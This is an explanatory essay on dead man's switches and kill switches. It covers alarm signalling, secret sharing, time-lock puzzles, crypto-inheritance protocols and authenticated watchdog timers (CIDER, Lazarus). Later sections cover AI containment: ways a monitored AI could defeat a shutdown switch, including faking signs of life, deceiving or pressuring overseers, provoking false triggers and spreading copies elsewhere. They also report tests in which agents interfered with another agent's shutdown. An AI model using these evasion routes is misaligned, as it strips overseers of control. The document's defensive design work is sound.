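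A shop's alarm might send signals over both broadband and a mobile network. UL Solutions, an American safety certification company, explains that a brief outage on one connection needs no response because the other still works. It calls losing both at nearly the same time a strong indicator of a criminal attack. In Britain, losing both while the alarm is set counts as a confirmed alarm and prompts a police response, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Important guidance on preventing dual path transmission failure* (2025). This works like a two-out-of-two vote, with each lost connection counting as one vote for an alarm.

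As with the five watchers, the benefit depends on the connections failing independently. FIA notes that a fire alarm can meet a requirement to be available 98% of the time with two connections that each work 96% of the time. Both connections would be down for about 14 hours a year if they failed independently, but for about 350 hours if they always failed together.

The guide also describes how a second connection can give no benefit. Many telephone lines now run over the internet, so if an alarm uses such a line alongside the building's computer network, a single fault in the building's equipment can cut off both. LPS 1277, a certification standard for these systems, is meant to prevent this. According to IFSEC Global's *The benefits of LPS 1277*, it requires at least two connections that use different technologies, each able to do the whole job alone.

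Shared failures have still become a serious nuisance. FMJ, a trade magazine for building managers, reports a significant rise in false alarms over two years and links it to weaknesses in dual-connection signalling. SecurityWorldMarket reports that network outages, maintenance and interference can affect both connections, especially in radio-based systems. Both reports come from the trade that sells these systems, which has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

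A short timeout makes the problem worse. For some British fire alarms, the monitoring centre must now be told within three minutes if both connections fail, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *AddSecure launches DP4 dual path signalling to meet new regs*. On a burglar alarm with fast reporting, several short outages can produce several confirmed alarms. The shop may then lose the reference number that entitles it to a police response, even if neither the owner nor the installer is at fault. A shop with only one connection would have had no confirmed alarms from the same outages.

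The industry advises testing the signal strength before asking the police to respond to lost connections, and considering whether lost connections should count as confirmed alarms at all. If the failures continue and its insurer agrees, the shop can move to a category with slower reporting. The British police chiefs' 2025 alarm policy now refers to industry guidance on preventing these failures, according to NSI's *Release of 2025 NPCC Security Systems Policy* (2025).

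Fire alarms can use the same connections, but the control panel shows the loss of both as a fault. The FIA also considers protection against substitution much less important for fire alarms than for burglar alarms. The difference makes sense, since burglar alarms have to withstand deliberate tampering. An AI cluster falls between the two, since most but not all of its silences will be accidental.

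### The price of another watcher

More watchers also involve more people and organisations, each of which can leak information, make mistakes or come under pressure. Even a plain heartbeat reveals when the cluster is down, and the behavioural checks would reveal much more to any watcher that also received them. If each watcher has a 1% chance per year of being broken into, the chance that at least one is broken into is 4.9% a year with five watchers and 9.6% with ten.

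One bad watcher is enough to cause a leak, but misusing the switch takes a quorum. With five watchers and the three-vote rule, the chance that intruders take over three in the same year is about one in 100,000 if the break-ins are independent. The break-ins won't be independent if all five watchers share a password or are maintained by the same supplier.

Putting the watchers in different countries has a similar tradeoff. No single government could order three of the five to stay silent, but five governments could each demand the data their local watcher holds. A watcher's operator may worry about being sued after a false trigger, and might set a much longer timeout than the company asked for without telling it. That watcher would vote too late in a real emergency. It would also appear to have failed in a test that withheld its heartbeats for only a few minutes, because it would not respond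 in that time.

The company can limit some of these risks by giving each watcher little information and few tasks. A watcher that only checks a signature and controls its own switches needs no access to the cluster and no information about the model. It can still cast a wrong vote, but it has few secrets to leak. A contract can set the timeout and protect the operator from lawsuits if the watcher votes as agreed.

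## Releasing secrets or authority without a single keeper

A watcher that only cuts the power needs no secrets. But if it has to publish a journalist's documents or pass on somebody's savings when a signal stops, someone has to hold the documents or the password until then. A lawyer with a sealed envelope could open it early, sell the contents or lose them in a fire. Giving copies to three lawyers makes a loss less likely but a leak more likely. Authority has the same problem. A password that lets a deputy take over the AI cluster when the chief engineer disappears also lets him take over at any other time.

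### Two shares out of three

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to split a secret into shares so that any group of a chosen size can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. The journalist can encrypt her documents, store the encrypted file anywhere, and split only the key.

Suppose the key is 6 and she wants any two of three lawyers to be able to recover it. She imagines a dial numbered from 0 to 10 and picks a random step, say 4. She starts at 6 and moves forward four places for each share, going from 10 back to 0. The first lawyer gets 10, the second gets 3 and the third gets 7.

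If the first two lawyers meet, they find that 3 is four places on from 10, so the step is 4. They go back four places from 10 and reach the key, 6. If the first and third lawyers meet instead, they find that 7 is eight places on from 10 in two steps, so the step is again 4.

The first lawyer alone can't rule out any key, because each key fits exactly one step and all the steps were equally likely. A key of 0 would mean the step was 10, a key of 1 would mean it was 9, and so on round the dial. Real keys are far too long to guess.

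Numbers that change by equal steps lie on a straight line, which two points determine. To require three shares, the journalist would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

Suppose each lawyer has a 10% chance of losing what he holds over the next 20 years and a 5% chance of leaking it, all independently.

| Arrangement | Key lost | Key leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer holds the key | 10% | 5% |
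| Three lawyers each hold a copy | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three shares recover it | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Only all three shares recover it | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two shares out of three is better than relying on a single keeper on both counts. It works much like a vote among watchers, except that nobody has to count the votes. Locks could do the same job, but they would be unwieldy. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want any six of them to be able to open a cabinet. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. A share of a secret, by contrast, is no longer than the secret itself.

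An intruder might steal one share this year and another in five years. The journalist can guard against this by picking a new step and issuing new shares of the same key. With a step of 9, the shares become 4, 2 and 0. An intruder with the old first share, 10, and the new second share, 2, would work out a step of 3 and the wrong key, 7. This helps only if the lawyers destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give the key, 6.

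But the shares don't enforce a waiting period. Two of the lawyers could meet at any time, recover the key and read everything, and the journalist might never find out. Prost (2022) points out in *Inheritance and Blockchain* that such collusion is especially hard to prevent when the secret must be kept for decades, because the holders may have to pass their shares on to other people.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

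The essay *Time-lock encryption* observes that it is hard to imagine how mathematics alone, without keepers, could detect an assassination and decrypt the victim's files. Mathematics can, however, keep a message locked until roughly a certain date.

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed a puzzle that a computer can solve only by doing a long series of calculations one after another. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. To hide the key 9, the sender publishes 9 + 16 = 25, and the solver subtracts the final 16 to recover the key.

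The sender can skip the ten squarings because she knows that 33 is 3 × 11. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 1,024. She can divide 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead, which gives 2⁴ = 16. As with signatures, real puzzles use numbers too large to factor, and nobody knows a shortcut without the factors.

A thousand computers are hardly better than one, since each squaring needs the previous result. A faster computer helps, though, which makes the opening date uncertain. In 1999 MIT published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that it expected to last until about 2034. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for three and a half years. Another team, with special hardware, was about to finish after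 two months. Rivest said that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much more than he predicted.

The solver also has to start promptly and keep going. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle until five years after it is published, it opens after about 15 years. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might work best for puzzles that take less than a month to solve.

They also described a version with keepers, who publish a new secret value every hour or so. The sender splits her key into shares and locks each one with a value that a keeper will publish on the chosen date. The keepers don't have to store anything for her. A network called drand now offers a similar service. When each time period arrives, the network's members jointly sign that period's number, and the signature unlocks any message set for that time. drand's *Timelock Encryption* says that the network for this service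 started with 18 organisations running 22 computers. If enough members were dishonest, they could open every future message early. A future quantum computer might also be able to do this. If the network shut down, its members would delete their keys, and messages set for later dates would stay locked.

drand lists passing on passwords after a death among the possible uses. But both methods depend only on the date, so the message opens whether the owner is dead or alive. Once she has handed over a puzzle, she can't extend it.

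### Timers on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger, such as Bitcoin's, that many computers keep identical copies of. Some blockchains run *smart contracts*, programs that make payments under rules that nobody can easily change. A coin owner could write a contract that pays her coins to her heirs in six months, and postpone the date whenever it gets close. After she dies, nobody postpones the date, so the contract pays her heirs on that date.

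The coins need no keeper, but the arrangement assumes that the blockchain will still be working, that the contract has no mistakes, and that the owner can always get a message onto the ledger in time. Prost objects that the owner must be constantly vigilant. A coma or a deliberate attack on her connection could stop her from postponing the date. If the contract allowed no postponements, she would have to choose a date when she was sure to be dead, and her heirs might wait half a century if she died in middle age.

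*Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026) describes several services of this kind. Liana, a free Bitcoin program, adds a recovery key that works only after a period of inactivity. The Bitcoin network enforces this waiting period. At the end of 2025, Nunchuk launched a paid service that uses the same mechanism.

A secret document is harder to handle than coins because anyone can read what is on a public ledger. Sarcophagus, another service, therefore pays keepers, whom it calls archaeologists. The owner encrypts a file for its recipient and adds an outer layer of encryption that only the archaeologist can remove. The owner has to renew this layer by set dates. If she misses a date, the archaeologist removes the layer and the recipient can open the file. The archaeologist never sees the contents, but he could presumably help the recipient open the file early.

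Deposits can discourage keepers from cheating. *Decentralized Release of Self-emerging Data using Smart Contracts* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) describes a design in which an encrypted key passes through a chain of keepers until a fixed release date. Each keeper pays a deposit and loses it if the contract detects misconduct. The contract can detect when a keeper destroys the key, but it can't detect an early leak on its own, so it offers a reward for reporting leaks.

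Li and Palanisamy argue that a keeper who wants only to make money does best by following the rules. They assume that the sender knows what the secret is worth and that the attacker and the keepers don't trust each other. These assumptions may be reasonable for exam papers, but they are less convincing for documents that could bring down a government, because the government's agents may care more about stopping the release than making a profit.

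### The Tales From the Crypt Protocol

An inactivity timer treats silence as death. In Prost (2022), in *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets*, silence has no effect until somebody bets money that the owner has died. This design, the Tales From the Crypt Protocol, is meant to let a blockchain recognise a death without a trusted official, and without revealing in advance which account belongs to whom. It works as follows:

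1. The owner recruits *registrars*, probably institutions, which lock up money as a guarantee of good conduct.
2. She encrypts a document that links her name to her account, publishes the encrypted version and gives each registrar a share of the key.
3. She publishes an announcement with her name, the fees for witnesses, the length of the deliberation period and the address of a separate deposit account.
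4. After her death, *witnesses* pay money into the deposit account to support the claim that she has died.
5. When the payments reach a threshold, which the announcement also gives, the deliberation period begins.
6. If money moves from the owner's account during that period, the network treats her as alive. The process stops, and she can take the witnesses' money.
7. If nothing moves, the registrars use their shares to decrypt the document and the network records the death. The witnesses get their stakes back with a fee, the registrars collect theirs, and the transfers to the heirs can begin.

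A witness loses his stake if his claim is false, so staking 1,000 coins for a fee of 20 is worthwhile only if he is more than about 98% sure that the owner is dead. Anyone can be a witness, so no single official can block the process or take a bribe to start it.

The owner no longer has to check in every few months, but she has to notice and answer any false claim. A rich witness could reach the threshold alone and wait until the owner was too ill to respond. Prost suggested requiring several payments spread over a long time, which would increase such a witness's risk of losing his stake.

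The registrars are another weak point because they can pool their shares at any time and find out which account is the owner's without anyone else knowing. Prost later noticed that the network is also supposed to watch for the owner's reply, a move from her account, without knowing which account is hers. If the registrars decrypt the document to identify the account, anyone willing to risk the threshold amount can expose the owner with a false claim.

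### A second key made of glass

The November 2026 revision adds a physical key, which Prost calls *baryonic* because it consists of ordinary matter. He proposes a glass disc 12 centimetres across with microscopic random bumps. A workshop would press three to five identical copies from a master and then destroy the master. A reading device uses a number to select which tiny spots to measure, and the measurements produce a secret key. No computer stores the key beforehand, so a thief can't copy it in a second. The thief could scan a whole stolen disc, but Prost estimates that this would take hours or longer.

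Decrypting the owner's document now takes two halves of a key, one from the registrars' shares and one from a disc. If the deliberation period ends without a reply, the registrars release their half. A *custodian*, such as a bank that keeps one of the discs, must then measure the disc and publish the complete key. If no custodian does this within a longer time limit, the process stops and the witnesses get their money back, minus a fee.

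This reverses the effect of silence at the last step. In the 2022 version, an owner who was unconscious throughout the deliberation period would lose her estate. In the revision, custodians who know she is alive can block the false claim by doing nothing.

| Attack | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars pool their shares early | They learn which account is the owner's | They get half a key, which reveals nothing |
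| Somebody makes a false claim to expose the owner | Works if registrars decrypt the document to find her account | Reveals nothing |
| A rich witness makes a claim while the owner is in hospital | Works | Works only if he can also use a disc |
| Somebody bribes the network to block the owner's reply | Works | Works only if he can also use a disc |
| An accomplice answers for a dead owner | Works | Works |

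In the last attack, Alice opens a nearly empty account, sets up the protocol and gives the key to Bob. When she dies, honest witnesses put up their stakes. Bob then uses the key to make it appear that she is alive, which stops the process and lets him take the witnesses' money. Physical keys don't help, because Alice can hand over an object as easily as a password. Removing the deliberation period would stop Bob, but then a living owner couldn't correct a false claim. The remaining protections are the witnesses' freedom to refuse the bet and Alice's concern for her reputation, which may not deter her because the theft happens after her death.

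The owner's reply can also be censored. Computers called *validators* select which messages go into the ledger, and a greedy heir could pay their operators to leave out the owner's reply until the deliberation period ended. If he also kept one of the discs, he could then confirm her death himself. Prost recommends choosing custodians who inherit nothing and setting deliberation periods of several weeks, because longer censorship costs more. For large estates, he suggests requiring several custodians to confirm the death.

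In the revision, the owner proves that she is alive by signing from the public deposit account, which keeps her main account hidden. But this creates a new target, because anyone who stole the deposit account's signing key could cancel every claim after her death and collect the stakes each time.

To receive money, an heir needs a disc and a secret number. The number is in a sealed envelope, which a notary might keep. The disc and number cannot be used until the network records the death, but after that a dishonest notary with access to a disc could claim the money before the heir does. Heirs can practise with a small trial payment while the owner is alive, and each custodian must prove once a year that its disc is still readable. These checks should reveal many faults that could otherwise stay hidden for decades.

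Prost's security arguments are informal, and he has not built the disc. Its reading time, error rate, lifespan and price are untested estimates. The case for splitting the key in two is stronger than the case for the disc, because it doesn't depend on the disc being impossible to copy. But if the disc became unreadable after 20 years, the protocol could not detect a death without a separate fallback.

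### Services that wait for inactivity

The services people use today are simpler, and most depend on a company. Google (2021) lets users choose 3, 6, 12 or 18 months of inactivity, after which it notifies up to ten people and can give them selected data. It warns the owner by phone and email a month beforehand. According to the University of Manitoba's Digital Death Directory, contacts get data this way only if the owner set it up in advance.

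Google's signs of life include sign-ins, Gmail use and check-ins from Android phones, according to Google's help page. This means the owner doesn't need to remember a monthly code. But if an automatic check-in is enough by itself, a phone left on its charger could delay the release after the owner dies.

Bitwarden, a password manager, starts its timer only when a chosen contact asks for access. According to Bitwarden's *Request & Grant Emergency Access*, the owner gets an email and can refuse. If she hasn't answered when the waiting time ends, the contact gets access. This resembles Prost's deliberation period, except that only people the owner has chosen can make a claim, and they stake no money. Bitwarden's *Emergency Access* explains that the company delivers the key to her passwords in a form that only the contact can decrypt. A contact she has refused can ask again.

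| Service | What starts the wait | What stops the release | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's account manager | The owner's last activity | Any recognised activity | Google |
| Bitwarden's emergency access | A contact's request | The owner's refusal | Bitwarden and the contact |
| Liana | A period without activity | Renewed activity by the owner | The Bitcoin network and the holder of the recovery key |
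| Sarcophagus | The owner's last renewal | Another renewal | The archaeologist and the recipient |

A service that waits for a request can use a shorter delay, because an owner who spends a month in hospital loses nothing unless somebody makes a claim. But the claimant chooses when the delay starts, so a nephew who knows the date of the owner's operation can send his request that morning. Google's timer would run out only after months of inactivity.

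### How long to wait

The wait before a release involves the same tradeoff as any timeout. Suppose the owner is out of reach for more than a week about once every 2 years, more than a month once every 20 years, more than three months once every 200 years, and more than a year once every 2,000 years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the risk of a premature release falls as the wait gets longer.

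| Wait after the last sign of life | Chance of a mistaken release within 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Nearly 100% |
| 1 month | 86% |
| 3 months | 18% |
| 1 year | 2% |

The longer wait also delays every rightful release. With a one-year wait, a widow might spend a year without the money for the mortgage.

How long the switch should wait depends partly on what the owner can repair after a mistaken release. If a contact gets her passwords while she is in hospital, she can change them when she comes home, although she can't undo what he has already read. Coins may be impossible to recover if the heirs won't return them. Published documents can't be withdrawn, which is a reason for a long wait. But if the journalist's documents concern an election next month, a switch that waits long enough to rule out a hospital stay would release them after the vote.

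## When the monitored system can interfere

William Skinner tied down his handle because his hand was tired, and most of the other failures so far were also accidents. But an intruder who has taken over the monitored system, or an AI model that has gone wrong, could study the switch and deliberately work against it. In controlled tests that Financial Express reported in September 2026, some AI agents interfered with another agent's shutdown, although the results don't show that a model could defeat a well-designed switch in real use.

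### Where a system could interfere

An intruder who controls a machine can make it keep reporting that all is well. Signatures and nonces don't prevent this *false sign of life* if the machine holds the signing key. An overseer can prevent it by signing the permission on a different machine, after checking evidence not written by the monitored system.

The overseer can be the weak point too. The engineer may renew the weekly lease because the model has written a reassuring report, or because somebody has threatened her. A *deceived or pressured overseer* gives genuine permission, so checking the signature won't reveal the problem. Requiring a second approver who relies on different evidence helps. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hardware and software system for containing dangerous AI models. Its human administrators are only partly trusted, so several of them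 would vote on important decisions. A model might also talk technicians into changing the machines, so people would regularly inspect the hardware for tampering and unauthorized equipment.

A *blocked message* is most dangerous when the system needs an order to stop, because the order may never arrive if it travels over a network that the system controls. Under a lease, the system stops by default unless the lease is renewed, so no order is needed. Similarly, if Guillotine's controlling software fails an internal check, Guillotine restarts in an offline mode that isolates the model.

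The system might also *disable the response* by tampering with the timer or with the part that cuts the power. Designers can guard against this by putting both on hardware that the system can't reach. Guillotine is a proposed design that would need new kinds of processor. Its controlling software runs on separate processors with their own memory, and the model's processors have no physical connection to that memory. The controlling processors can pause the model, read its memory or turn its processors off. At one of Guillotine's six levels of isolation, the model loses all its inputs and outputs but its processors stay on, so the overseer can examine memory that cutting the power would have wiped. More drastic measures include machinery that disconnects the network cables or floods the data centre.

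A slower method is for the system to *provoke false triggers* by going silent now and then until the staff get fed up and switch the device off themselves. The company can make this harder by choosing a mild first response, so that each false trigger causes little disruption. It can also require several people to approve any bypass and have the bypass expire automatically after a few hours.

The number of false triggers is also evidence of whether the system is interfering. With the eleven-miss rule from the discussion of timeouts, the company expected about 2.4 false triggers in ten years. If false triggers were independent, the chance of three in a given month would be about one in 760,000. A failing router is still a more likely explanation than deliberate interference, but disconnecting the switch during a sudden run of false triggers would be unwise.

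None of these remedies stops activity that has moved to machines the switch can't shut down. The company has to limit what can leave its own machines, and other companies have to notice when a copy of the system turns up on theirs.

### The main rule

A lease stops a system when permission stops arriving and the timer runs out. A system that will do anything to keep running could make its own permission, tamper with the timer or, if it can do neither, cut off communication. The main rule is therefore that the monitored system must not be able to produce its own permission or reach the timer, and that cutting off communication must leave it worse off than before.

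| Switch | Can the system produce its own permission? | Can it reach the timer? | Can it profit from silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watchdog timer | Yes, because the program resets it | Sometimes | No |
| Heartbeats to a remote watcher, which sends back an order to stop | Yes | No | Yes, if it can cut the connection that carries the order |
| Weekly clockwork timer | No | No | No |

The clockwork timer passes all three tests, although a model that can email the engineer may still persuade her to wind it. The rule doesn't help if the overseer is deceived or if a copy of the system is already running somewhere else. It also assumes that the system will try to keep running, but an intruder who only wants to cause damage may welcome a shutdown.

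### A timer that needs a signed ticket

An intruder who takes over a program can keep resetting its ordinary watchdog timer indefinitely. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) solved this with an *authenticated watchdog timer*, which can be reset only with signed tickets from a remote server. Their system, CIDER, is for small internet-connected computers, such as those in traffic lights, lifts and air-quality sensors.

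In a talk about CIDER, Xu and colleagues imagined an intruder taking over all the smart traffic lights in California. CIDER would let the company's server, called the *hub*, make every light restart with repaired software within a set time, such as four hours, of discovering the attack, so technicians wouldn't have to visit every light.

When a device starts, CIDER gives the timer a time limit, perhaps one day, and the hub's public key. Until the next restart, no software on the device can undo this. The device's main software, its *firmware*, then has to keep obtaining more time:

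1. The firmware gets a new nonce from the timer.
2. It sends the nonce to the hub, along with a signed report of which firmware is running.
3. If the hub accepts the report, it signs a ticket that contains the nonce and a number of seconds.
4. The firmware passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the signature and the nonce and adds the seconds to the time remaining.

The firmware carries all the messages, even though an intruder may control it. The signature and the nonce prevent the firmware from forging a ticket or reusing an old one. If it withholds a ticket, the timer runs out and the device restarts.

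The same thing happens if the intruder blocks the connection to the hub, because signed tickets can no longer arrive. Without them the system restarts, which removes him, so the hub can stop signing tickets instead of sending a restart order that he could block.

The hub has to keep count of the time it grants. If the timer starts at 24 hours and the hub adds four hours every four hours, the timer never has more than 24 hours left, so the device restarts within a day of the last ticket. If the hub signed every request it received, an intruder could accumulate weeks of running time.

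### Restoring the device after a restart

A restart is little use if the intruder's software starts again afterward. CIDER's startup code therefore runs first after every restart and closes several *latches*, which are locks that software can close but only a restart can open. One kind hides the device's secret key, and another prevents changes to CIDER's code. The startup code then starts the firmware and stops running. The firmware can't observe or interfere with the startup code, because the two never run at the same time.

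CIDER also checks that the hub has approved the firmware. Normally the firmware has already fetched a *BootTicket*, a signed approval for one more start, so the device can start without contacting the hub. If there is no BootTicket, CIDER runs a small recovery program, which gets one from the hub or downloads replacement firmware. The device then restarts, and CIDER checks the signature of any replacement before installing it.

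The recovery program is the part of CIDER most exposed to attack, because it has to handle data from the internet. CIDER therefore treats it as untrusted, like the firmware, and closes the latches and starts the timer before running it. If an intruder takes over the program, the timer restarts the device after a few seconds or minutes.

BootTickets save time but weaken the guarantee a little. If the firmware already has a ticket when the hub discovers a flaw, the flawed version can start once more. With a one-day timer, it could then run for almost two days instead of one.

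### Tests on three small computers

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three boards that cost from about $15 to $240. None had a built-in authenticated timer, so the researchers attached a second board, whose main chip cost less than $3. They thought a simpler pair of chips could do the same job for less than $1.

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
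| Start without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start with a BootTicket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Start without a BootTicket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.5 s |
| Start with new firmware | 15.6 s | 20.8 s | 30.2 s |
| Slowdown with a timer ticket every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| Slowdown with a timer ticket every 5 minutes | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

Once the device is running, the tickets add almost no overhead. Starting takes noticeably longer, especially on the Nucleo, the cheapest board, where the cryptography is slow. The new firmware in the test was only 4 kilobytes, so a larger update would take longer. The boards ran their usual software normally with a ticket every 15 seconds, and over a full day with one every four hours.

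These tests show that CIDER is practical and uses few resources, but they don't measure how well it resists an attack. The argument that it is secure depends on several assumptions.

### What CIDER takes for granted

Xu and colleagues assume that the hub is secure. An intruder in the hub could sign tickets indefinitely or install their own software on every device. The assumption would be hard to justify at an AI company, where the monitored model may be helping to write the hub's software.

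CIDER's design also assumes that the hardware works correctly, that the most critical parts of CIDER's code have no flaws, and that the attacker is remote. It does not cover someone who physically tampers with a traffic light, for example. Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a system meant to stop attacks on thousands of devices at once, since few attackers would visit them all.

CIDER doesn't detect attacks either. The hub keeps signing tickets as long as the firmware's fingerprint matches an approved version. If an attack leaves the fingerprint unchanged, the device can keep running until somebody notices the attack and tells the hub to stop signing. The guaranteed time limit starts only then. In this respect CIDER is closer to a kill switch that the monitored system can't block.

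The last assumption is that nobody can block the connection forever. Xu and colleagues cite the security company Symantec, which found that less than 1% of one common type of attack, which floods a network with traffic, lasted more than 24 hours in the third quarter of 2015. The figure is old, but network operators can usually stop such attacks, so the assumption seems reasonable.

The device may restart during the block and be unable to get its firmware approved. A sensor that only sends data to the hub may be able to wait. A lift could instead start in a *safe mode*, running protected firmware that lets it carry passengers but keeps the network connection off. Without a safe mode, an intruder who blocks the tickets can't gain control of the lift that way but can put it out of service.

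### Lazarus and a later analysis

Even a $3 chip adds a lot to the cost of a very cheap device. In *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), Huber, Hristozov and colleagues adapted CIDER for chips that cost between a few cents and a few dollars. Their system, Lazarus, runs the timer as software in a protected area of the main processor, which the firmware can't enter.

The protected software controls the chip's ordinary watchdog, which on most chips can wait only a few minutes. To get a longer timeout, the software resets the watchdog a fixed number of times and then stops. With a one-minute watchdog, ten resets give a timeout of about ten minutes. A valid ticket from the hub restarts the count.

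Lazarus also protects devices from intruders who want to disable them permanently. The firmware can use some parts of the chip only through the protected software, which blocks dangerous requests. These parts include the permanent memory, which wears out with heavy use, and the power settings, which affect the timer's clock.

On the one board Huber and colleagues tested, fetching a ticket every minute took 0.8% of the processor's time. Lazarus added less than 1.5 seconds to a normal start, and installing new firmware took less than 16 seconds. Lazarus avoids the cost of a separate timer, but its timer shares a processor with the software it may have to stop, so keeping the two separate depends on the processor's protected area having no serious flaws. Like CIDER's designers, they also assume that the hub is secure and that nobody can block the connection indefinitely.

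Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024), in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, concluded that neither system gives the unconditional recovery it promised. Attackers could still make devices unavailable and, in some cases, prevent recovery. They proposed adding two ways to start a device. In one, the device checks whether a network problem or an attack on its software caused the disruption. In the other, it provides a minimal service until the attack ends.

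Under a network attack, devices with the repair were available 99.95% of the time, losing 43 seconds a day, while those with Lazarus were available 1.66% of the time, or 24 minutes a day. But Al Atiiq and Gehrmann count a device as available even when it provides only the minimal service, so a traffic light that could only flash red would presumably count. The repair still seems worthwhile, because an attacker gains less from silencing a device that keeps doing its most important job.

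### A copy somewhere else

Even a perfect timer can't stop copies of an AI system running on machines the timer doesn't control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises this objection to off-switches in general, because a decentralised system has no central switch.

Copies may also be easier to make and harder to find than people expect. Ordinary training already puts many copies of a model's weights on different chips and in saved files, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Today's leading models are small enough that a dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

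How serious an escape is depends on where the copies are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) contrast an escaped system in a few data centres, which people could find and shut off, with one spread across home computers or a network of hijacked machines, which might be effectively impossible to track down. *The Closing Window* mentions a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

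The main reply is that losing most of its computing power would still slow the system down. Suppose the company's cluster can run 1,000 copies of a model at once, and the model has found enough computing power elsewhere to run ten more. If the switch cuts the cluster's power, the number of copies falls from 1,010 to 10. A project that all 1,010 could have finished in a week would take the remaining ten almost two years, assuming the work can be divided evenly among copies. People could use that time to repair weak systems, warn others and search for the remaining copies.

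This is a good reply for large projects, but it doesn't help much when one copy is enough to cause harm, such as by publishing a stolen password. The surviving copies may also find more computers. If their number doubled every month, they would be back to 1,010 in just under seven months. Technical progress would help them too because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it steadily reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

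Some effects would continue even if the AI had no copy of itself running elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced, so switching off the original might help without stopping the wider process. For example, a hundred companies may be running a program that the AI wrote.

Outside companies can make it harder for copies to spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks by the services an escaped system might use, such as cloud providers, online banks and freelancing sites. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes making cloud providers legally liable if they don't take steps to keep such systems off their machines. A provider that found one could shut off the affected part of its service, and many providers doing this would act as a decentralised off-switch. The paper notes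 that this would have limited use if the AI could easily manipulate or get round the providers' monitoring.

### The power to withhold permission

A switch that nobody can bypass gives a lot of power to the person who renews it. If a hospital depends on an AI system with an hourly lease, whoever holds the signing key could demand money and threaten to stop signing. They could even carry out the threat and deny it, because a missed renewal looks like an ordinary fault, whereas a kill switch requires someone to give an order.

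Shorter leases make the threat stronger. A hospital with an hour left on its lease can't find another supplier in time, but one with a year left probably can. Longer leases would therefore weaken the threat, but they would also make it slower to stop a runaway system. The hospital could reduce the harm by keeping a simpler system that works without the lease, like the lift's safe mode.

Sharing the power to renew also helps. If any three of five holders can renew the lease, one holder's refusal has no effect, and a blackmailer who holds one key needs two accomplices. But three dishonest or frightened holders could still keep a runaway system running.

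The same problem exists between countries. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for a "symmetric international off-switch", which countries including the United States, Britain and China would set up together to deactivate AI systems worldwide in an emergency. If it stopped everyone's systems, a government that threatened to use it would also threaten its own economy, though that might not worry a government whose country used little AI.

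Clear rules about who may stop a system, and when, would make abuse easier to recognise, but they often seem to be missing. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez's 2026 paper *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical.

Critics of the 2025 proposal pointed out that the holder could also threaten the AI system itself. Such a threat works only if the AI has some motive to keep running.

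### An AI that wants to be switched off

Almost any goal could give an AI a motive to keep running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a machine that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers instead giving an AI the main goal of getting itself shut down. The AI would do useful work only if it couldn't achieve that goal. The idea builds on earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and by Goldstein and Robinson.

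Conitzer imagines an AI inside two nested *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what it can do. The inner one is deliberately a little weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. A button between them shuts the AI down. A weak AI can't reach the button, so it keeps working. An AI with dangerous abilities can break out of the inner sandbox and then presses the button.

Developers need to give the AI a way to trigger its own shutdown for each dangerous ability. If they worry about it getting unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they worry about it manipulating people, they can have it shut down when it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone. The AI has a reason to set off these tripwires, whereas it might try to hide from ordinary ones.

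Conitzer also gives an informal proof that the method would work if four things were true. A simplified version treats ability as a single score. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at 80 and can leave the inner sandbox at 60:

- **A way out.** Every AI that scores 60 or more can leave the inner sandbox.
- **No big jumps.** The developers test an AI that scores between 60 and 80 before they try anything stronger.
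- **The right goal.** That AI leaves the sandbox and presses the button at once.
- **Restraint.** The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Under these conditions, nobody builds an AI that scores 80. But if the developers go straight from an AI that scores 55 to one that scores 85, they get no warning. Real abilities also don't fit on one scale, so an AI might be poor at the puzzles and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers.

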